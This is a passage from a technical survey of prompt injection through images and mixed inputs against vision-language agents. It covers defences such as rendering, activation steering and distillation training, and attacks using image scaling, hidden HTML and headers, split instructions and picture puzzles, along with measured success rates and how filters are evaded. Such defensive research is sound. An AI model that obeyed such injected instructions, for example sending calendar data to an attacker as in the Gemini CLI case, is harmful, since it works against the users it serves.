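Models read rendered pages well, but their errors matter most in strings with no redundancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 99.4% of words correctly from AgentDojo pages, but only 92.7% of those containing a digit, an email symbol or a web address. Many errors involved long runs of digits, where models repeated a group or miscounted zeros. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill could lose money through such an error even without an attack.

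The same errors may make the defence look slightly safer than it is. AgentDojo counts a malicious transfer only if it goes to the right account, so an attack isn't counted as successful if the agent obeys the injection but misreads the account number. When Zhang and colleagues also counted attempted harmful actions with wrong or missing details, the ASR for rendered text with the fixed wordings rose by at most 6.2 percentage points, as it did on Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 41.5% to 47.7%).

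In customer-service tasks without attacks, rendering lowered success by at most 2.1 points on the three models tested. It did more harm in programming tasks, where an agent has to quote the existing code exactly to edit a file. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted code wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The model could often retry, so the share of software problems it solved fell less, from 66% to 57%. GPT-5.4 mini's share fell from 66% to 56%, while Kimi-K2.6's stayed at 65%. Costs in these two sets of tasks rose by between 26% and 55%.

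Long documents also need to be split across several page images. When Zhang and colleagues rendered long tool results as single tall images, Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion fell from 90% to 14%, largely because its interface rejected many of the images as too tall. Splitting the text into pages raised completion to 99%.

#### When the attacker's content is already an image

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Pictionary gives no protection against an injection in a screenshot or a scanned document. The attacker's words are already in an image, which is where the defence would have moved them.

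*Repeat-After-Me* shows that image injections remain a risk. They succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, while none of the fixed wordings tested on DirectInject worked on either model when rendered as images. *Repeat-After-Me* also used a stricter criterion for success, since success on DirectInject doesn't depend on the tool's arguments. Its long search for effective wording probably explains much of the gap.

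The attacker's control over the layout may also explain some of it. When *Repeat-After-Me* moved the injected line from the top of the page to the centre, the ASR fell from 47% to 0% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 18% on Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 63% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who supplies an image can choose the position, letter size and contrast. Pictionary removes most of those choices by drawing all the text in one plain style, but someone who writes a whole email can still put the injection in its first line.

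Many agents receive text and images together. *Repeat-After-Me* simulated an agent, based on the open-source OpenClaw, that reads messages in a public chat channel. Injections in text alone succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With an injected image attached, the rates were 90% and 100%. Rendering the text of such a message would leave the image unchanged.

The preference for typed instructions comes from training, so it could shrink as models change. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions rendered as images, and the attack success rate for rendered injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train models to work from screenshots may unintentionally have the same effect.

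### Steering the model while it answers

ARGUS works on a model's activations, the vectors the model computes in each layer, instead of its input. Lu and colleagues recorded these activations as the model processed attacked inputs followed by either the answer the user wanted or the one the attacker wanted. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell the two cases apart. In most layers the probes were nearly 100% accurate, so the activations show whose instruction the model is following.

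For an activation a, the probe computes the score w · a + b, which is positive when the model seems to be following the attacker. ARGUS moves the activation in the opposite direction:

$$a' = a - \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\|w\|^2}\right)$$

If the score is −τ or lower, α is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, substituting a′ into the score gives −τ, a typical value for a model that is following the user's instructions. ARGUS uses a fixed strength for the first token of the answer and this formula for the rest. Lu and colleagues also searched for a direction w that reduced obedience to the attacker without making the answers worse.

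A second probe decides beforehand whether the input contains an injection, so that steering doesn't disturb clean inputs. A third check replaces the finished answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker. This check reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL from 4.3% to 0.1%. The whole procedure adds about 3 milliseconds per image.

Steering starts only after the probe detects an injection, so an attack that the probe misses reaches an undefended model. The probe made no errors on the test images, but these had the same plain strips of text as the training images. The strips are outside the picture, at the left or right in Lu and colleagues' description and at the top or bottom in Hong and colleagues' version of the dataset.

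When Hong and colleagues retested ARGUS with a wider range of injected instructions, the attack success rate for images on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 0.1% to 4.4%. They also report that the image version refused 82.9% of ordinary school mathematics problems on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The original might refuse fewer, because Lu and colleagues' design applies the final check only after detecting an injection, and Hong and colleagues say their re-creation is approximate. A check trained on one kind of question and answer could still misjudge others.

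### Training on a copy with the injection erased

Hong and colleagues' own defence, ERASE, uses a mask during training and none afterwards. They know where the injection is in each training image because they put it there. The training has four steps:

1. Paint the injected region white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.
2. Give the attacked image to the model being trained, called the student, and let it write an answer.
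3. Give the erased image to a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher. At each point in the student's answer, compute the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token.
4. Adjust the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If x is the attacked input, x̄ the erased one and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, the student minimises the average over t of

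$$\ell_t = \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical. In the email example, the teacher would see a delivery schedule with a blank strip, and the student would see the same schedule with the sender's instruction in that strip. The student would learn to answer as if the strip were blank. After training, the student receives the unmodified image, so nobody has to locate the injected instruction.

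Training the model on its own answer to a copy of the image with the injected region erased also encourages it to keep using the rest of the image. A model trained only to avoid the attacker's output could learn to ignore too much of the image.

Hong and colleagues tested both sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that takes text, images, audio and video, on 1,000 attacked images. SecOPD, included for comparison, is a similar training method designed for injections in text.

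| Model and defence | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none | 51.7% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| 3B, ARGUS | 51.7% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| 3B, SecOPD | 51.6% | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| 3B, ERASE | 52.0% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| 7B, none | 59.3% | 46.6% | 8.3% |
| 7B, ARGUS | 59.2% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 7B, SecOPD | 58.4% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 7B, ERASE | 59.2% | 59.7% | 0.0% |

With ERASE, both models answered at least as many questions correctly on attacked images as the undefended models did on clean ones. ERASE leads SecOPD by 1 to 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The attacks were also weak. The undefended 3B model followed only 46 of the 1,000 injections, so an attack success rate of zero here is less impressive than it would be against *Repeat-After-Me*'s attacks.

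Hong and colleagues also measured how much the injection still influences the model, even when the model doesn't obey it. On 100 attacked images, they counted how often erasing the injected region changed the 3B model's most likely next token. It changed at 20.4% of positions with no defence, 9.1% with ARGUS and 0.6% with ERASE. A mask that covers the injection before the encoder would reduce this to zero, because the injection would never reach the model. ERASE comes close to zero without a mask, but only on images like the ones measured.

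#### New instructions in the old positions

The training images and the original test images contain different injected instructions. Hong and colleagues later added a broader test with 75 instructions from 15 categories, such as changing the language of the answer or inserting an advertisement. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. ERASE reduced the attack success rate from 6.3% to zero on the 3B model and from 16.9% to 0.1% on the 7B model.

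The broader test changed only the wording of the injected instructions. It used the same pictures and positions, and the same style of text, with black letters on a white strip along an edge. It therefore shows that the defence works on unfamiliar instructions, but not whether it works on text across the middle of a picture, a coloured pop-up or a sign on a wall. Text detectors trained on injections at a single position often did badly at other positions, so this defence might well fail in similar ways. Hong and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

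The model's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, fell from 81.9% to 79.1% after training on attacked images. A drop would be expected if the model had simply learned to disregard printed text. But the score fell almost as far, to 79.8%, after training on attacked audio, which contains no printed text, so the strips in the attacked images are probably not the main cause.

Some injections don't fit the training method. When the attacker writes over information that the user needs, erasing the injection also erases that information, and the student learns from a teacher that lacks it. For a whole-image perturbation, the erased copy would be blank. A defender could instead give the teacher the unattacked image. Hong and colleagues tried this with their text strips, and the 3B model answered 52.6% of questions correctly on attacked images, compared with 54.1% when they used erased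 copies. No attacks succeeded in either case. They did not try it with optimised perturbations or patches, so whether this kind of training would protect against them is unknown.

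## Injections that lie outside what the filter inspects

The software around a model may hold several versions of one input. For an emailed delivery schedule, these could be the attached screenshot, a smaller copy for the encoder, and the email's text and metadata. A defence can remove every injection from one version but leave an injection in another that the model receives.

### Text that appears only after resizing

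*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploads an image that looks harmless, the software shrinks it for the model, and the smaller copy contains readable instructions. In the demonstration, the model followed them and sent the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. The assistant could access the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects apps, and the default settings approved every tool call without asking the user.

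The attack also worked on several other products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone. One of them, Vertex AI Studio, showed the user the full-size image while the model received the smaller one, so even a careful user would not have noticed the text.

Shrinking an image combines several pixels into one. The common bicubic method calculates each new pixel from 16 original pixels, giving some more weight, so a pattern that is hard to see at full size can dominate the smaller copy. The result depends on the resizing method and the software library, and Trail of Bits had to work out which ones each product used. Trail of Bits advises against relying on a less vulnerable method, because the attack is not limited to the three methods it studied.

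Whether a filter can catch such text depends on when it runs. If x is the uploaded file, r the resizing step and s the sanitisation, the model receives one of two images:

$$r(s(x)) \quad \text{or} \quad s(r(x))$$

When an injection becomes readable only after the image is shrunk, an OCR-based filter that runs before resizing finds no readable text in the full-size file and changes nothing. A filter that runs after resizing checks the same pixels as the encoder. A defence that has to recognise the injection should therefore run after the last resizing step, and if the model receives both tiles and a shrunken copy of the image, the defence should check all of them. A developer who uses a commercial API may not know how the provider resizes images. If the provider documents a size that it leaves unchanged, the developer can resize the image to that size first and check the result.

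Covering masks can run before resizing, because they don't have to recognise anything. If a mask m hides every pixel the attacker altered, the masked images x′ ∖ m and x ∖ m are identical and stay identical after resizing. A mask applied after resizing would need a small margin, because an altered pixel can affect new pixels just outside its region. Neither order helps if the attacker supplies the whole image and spreads the hidden text across it.

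In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how much an image has to shrink before a VLM reports an instruction hidden in it. They hid instructions in 300 images of textured scenes, such as foliage and woven fabric, and asked four commercial VLMs what text they could see. An attack succeeded if the model missed the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it in a smaller copy. The average success rate was 58.8% at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 × 128 and 5.6% at 336 × 336.

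These images are dangerous mostly when they are shrunk drastically. Other scaling attacks may work better. Trail of Bits matched its images to each product's resizing method, and *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87–91% for attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

An agent can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues put their images on web pages, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 67.7% of cases but took a related harmful action in only 4.0%.

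Processing the whole image gave almost no protection. In a separate test on 100 images, 68% of attacks on undefended Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded. Blurring, JPEG compression, two other transformations and random masking with a vote all left the rate between 67% and 69%. The hidden text is probably part of the image's broad pattern of light and dark, which survives all of these.

Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text found in the full-size image with the text found in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller copies but not in the original. On 70 new attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the number of successes from 43 to 17. After Zhao and colleagues retrained the attack on images that had evaded ScaleGuard, 17 of 40 attacks succeeded without the defence and 6 with it.

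ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test, but a false-alarm rate of about 4% could still produce this result. Attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. Under a stricter judge, 15.7% of the first 70 attacks succeeded without the defence and 5.7% with it. ScaleGuard requires ten readings of each image and doesn't provide cleaned versions of the images it rejects.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product has to transform an image, it should show the user the version the model receives. But a preview is little use for an agent that works unattended. The company considers explicit user confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call a stronger defence, and this works even if every filter has missed the text.

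### Headers, hidden HTML and link destinations

Injections can also appear in response headers, the lines of technical information that a web server sends with each page and browsers don't display. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers for known injection phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 54.5% of the affected pages had an injection in the headers, and 45.4% had one in the response body.

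Very few of these injections would appear in a screenshot. About 70% were in places that browsers never draw, such as headers, comments and metadata. Of the 4,608 in ordinary HTML elements, the page's styling hid 2,703, for example with tiny letters or text in the background colour. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages.

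A filter that inspects only screenshots could have caught about 1.5% of the injections the search found. The search would have missed text inside images, so this figure doesn't show how common image injections are. An agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't receive the invisible injections either. The risk arises when the model receives the HTML or headers but the defence checks only the screenshot.

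Many of the injections came from site owners who wanted to deter scrapers or identify bots, and most had little effect. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
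| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Headers were the most common location, but models rarely followed injections in the one format that included headers, partly because some inputs were too long for the model to process.

Sanitising a page by removing its HTML tags may increase the risk from injections, because it can keep the words of a hidden element while deleting the markup that shows it was hidden. Models followed injections in plain text more than three times as often as in snapshots, and errors were rare in both formats.

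A screenshot may also not show where a link leads. AdaptiveVPI, the web-agent benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 360 pages with pop-ups that make ordinary requests, such as asking the user to sign in again. The button leads to a malicious download, a fake sign-in form or a page that asks for permissions. The address is in the HTML, and each pop-up's wording appears with all three destinations, so the screenshot doesn't show what a click will do. A defence would have to look up the address and judge it before the agent clicks.

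Masking the pop-up could still protect an agent that works only from screenshots, because it would no longer see a button to click. An agent that also receives a list of page elements might find the button in that list.

*MobileInject* (2026) tested phone agents that receive a screenshot together with a text description of the screen. An injected instruction succeeded more often when it appeared in both than in either one alone, even when the agent encountered it the same number of times. Cleaning only the screenshot should therefore weaken the attack, but it leaves a complete copy of the instruction in the text.

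### Instructions split between text and image

An attacker can also divide an instruction so that no single part looks harmful. *CrossGuard* (2025) studies jailbreaks in which the text and the image each seem safe but together make a harmful request, and reports that existing guardrails handle these much worse than explicit requests. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) describes a similar weakness when a harmful picture is split into several images. Models still refused if one piece was recognisably harmful, but not if the harmful features were spread across all the pieces.

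The same idea applies to text. *Divide and Inject* (2026) splits an instruction into two incomplete fragments in a long document and adds a cue for the agent to combine them, so the injection could get past a classifier that checks one sentence at a time.

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed results on injections that combine text and images. Its attack, CrossInject, has three parts: a small change to every pixel of an image, an optimised addition to the user's request, and an instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads. The instruction is in plain words, so a filter that checked the document or page might find it. The attacker also needs some control over the user's request, which the sender of an email would not normally have.

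Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two agents, one that writes recipes and one that writes poems. The attacker tried to make them classify the sentiment of a text instead. The table gives attack success rates when the instruction was in a local document.

| Agent and model | Full attack | Without the image part | Blurred image | Defensive prompt | Blur and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
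| Recipes, Qwen2-VL | 97.0% | 69.0% | 95.0% | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Recipes, Phi-3.5-vision | 90.0% | 73.3% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 83.7% |
| Poems, Qwen2-VL | 84.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Poems, Phi-3.5-vision | 90.0% | 67.3% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 71.0% |

The third column shows the best result that cleaning the image could achieve. Even if a defence removed the image part perfectly, between 67% and 78% of the attacks would still succeed. The blur did not come close to that limit in any of the four cases. It lowered the success rate by only 2.8 percentage points on average, so most of the image's influence remained.

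The defensive prompt, which reminds the agent of its role, lowered the rate by 6.7 points on average. Using both defences lowered it by 8.9 points, but in the two cases with Qwen2-VL the combination did worse than the prompt alone.

Splitting an attack across channels also weakens the guarantee that covering masks can give. Consider the earlier rule that an assistant may forward mail only if it asks to do so under every mask, meaning that g is always 1. If t′ is text that the attacker has altered and m* again hides the whole image part, then

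$$\min_{m \in M} g(x' \setminus m,\ t') \;\le\; g(x \setminus m^*,\ t')$$

The altered text is still on the right-hand side of the inequality. If the text has no effect without the image, that side is 0 and the rule blocks the attack. If the text can trigger the action alone, the inequality gives no guarantee. To get one, a defender would have to know how the model responds to every text an attacker might write, or mask the text as well.

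An attack can also change how the model interprets the user's words without altering them. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to an image can make the model carry out a different task from the one in the prompt. The attacker has to know the prompt in advance. Across six models and three sets of images, the attack succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, but older models did much to raise that figure. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest model tested, it succeeded between 9% and 21% of the time on one set of images, depending on which model the attacker had used to make them.

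A filter that checks the user's text would miss the attack, because all of it is in the image. For the same reason, defences that act on the image can work well. On five models, random masking with SmoothVLM kept the attack success rate below 10% in every test. The rate was between 6% and 25% with JPEG compression, and between 5% and 39% with random resizing. Yang and colleagues did not report testing these defences against an attacker who adapts to them, and the original test of SmoothVLM against such an attacker was inconclusive.

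### Instructions without words

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes injections made from picture puzzles. In one demonstration, a model received pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe, and wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". Other sequences of pictures led to commands that read or deleted a file. The pictures contained no words, so there was no text for an OCR program to extract or a keyword filter to match.

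These demonstrations come without success rates, so they don't show how often a puzzle would divert a model from a user's task. NVIDIA attributes the attack's success to models' ability to reason about images directly and to training that teaches them to solve visual puzzles. If that is right, the attack may become easier as models improve.

Some kinds of masking can still work against a puzzle. If its icons sit together in a small area, a covering mask hides them just as it would hide text. If they are far apart, the defender needs several masks. Random masking would probably leave the icons recognisable, for the same reason it leaves large letters readable. A locator that measures influence on the answer instead of reading words might find the icons, but nobody appears to have tested this.

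NVIDIA recommends checking what the model is about to do and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. An unrequested command to delete a file is suspicious whether it came from a sentence, a puzzle or a hidden header. Output checks are less useful when the injection only changes a fact in a summary.

### How detectors fare against an adaptive attacker

In AdaptiveVPI's adaptive attacks, a language model uses the defence's feedback to rewrite the pop-up and change the page's appearance. An attack counts as a compromise only if the agent completes the harmful action before the defence raises an alarm.

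The earlier figure of about 92% is based on average compromise rates of 91.87% for agents that work only from screenshots and 91.99% for agents that also receive a list of page elements. The table shows some of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Screenshot only, adaptive | With element list, fixed attack | With element list, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not applicable | 89.3% | not applicable |
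| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, an action check | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| ICD, examples in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Adaptation explains only part of the high averages. With the fixed pop-ups, the average across defences was already 78% for screenshot-only agents and 81% for the others. Most defences rarely detected the fixed pop-ups as attacks, although several stopped nearly all the pop-ups from VPI-Bench, whose harmful purpose is explicit.

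Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which had little to do with the pop-up's instructions. Once the attacker could adapt the page's appearance, the compromise rate rose to about 80%. The attacker also didn't need to test pages on the target agent, since pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B compromised two other models at average rates between 84% and 95%.

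Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the detector WARD-2B on the attack pages, and the compromise rate on the fixed pages fell to zero. But the detector then flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 77% for agents with an element list, compared with 1% before. It may have learned to recognise pop-ups in general, which would explain both the zero compromise rate and the false alarms.

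None of these defences masks any part of the input, so the results apply to masking only when a defence must recognise an injection before removing it. TaCo-Guard, for example, blurs a sign only if a language model scores its text as hostile. A politely worded request to log in could score low for the same reason it passed the detectors.

A covering-mask certificate still holds if an attacker rewrites or recolours a pop-up, as long as the pop-up fits inside one of the masks and the certificate's other conditions are met. The certificate doesn't cover text in the element list or a pop-up larger than the masks. It also doesn't cover the fake sign-in page, because the attacker controls every pixel and a mask would have to hide the whole screenshot.
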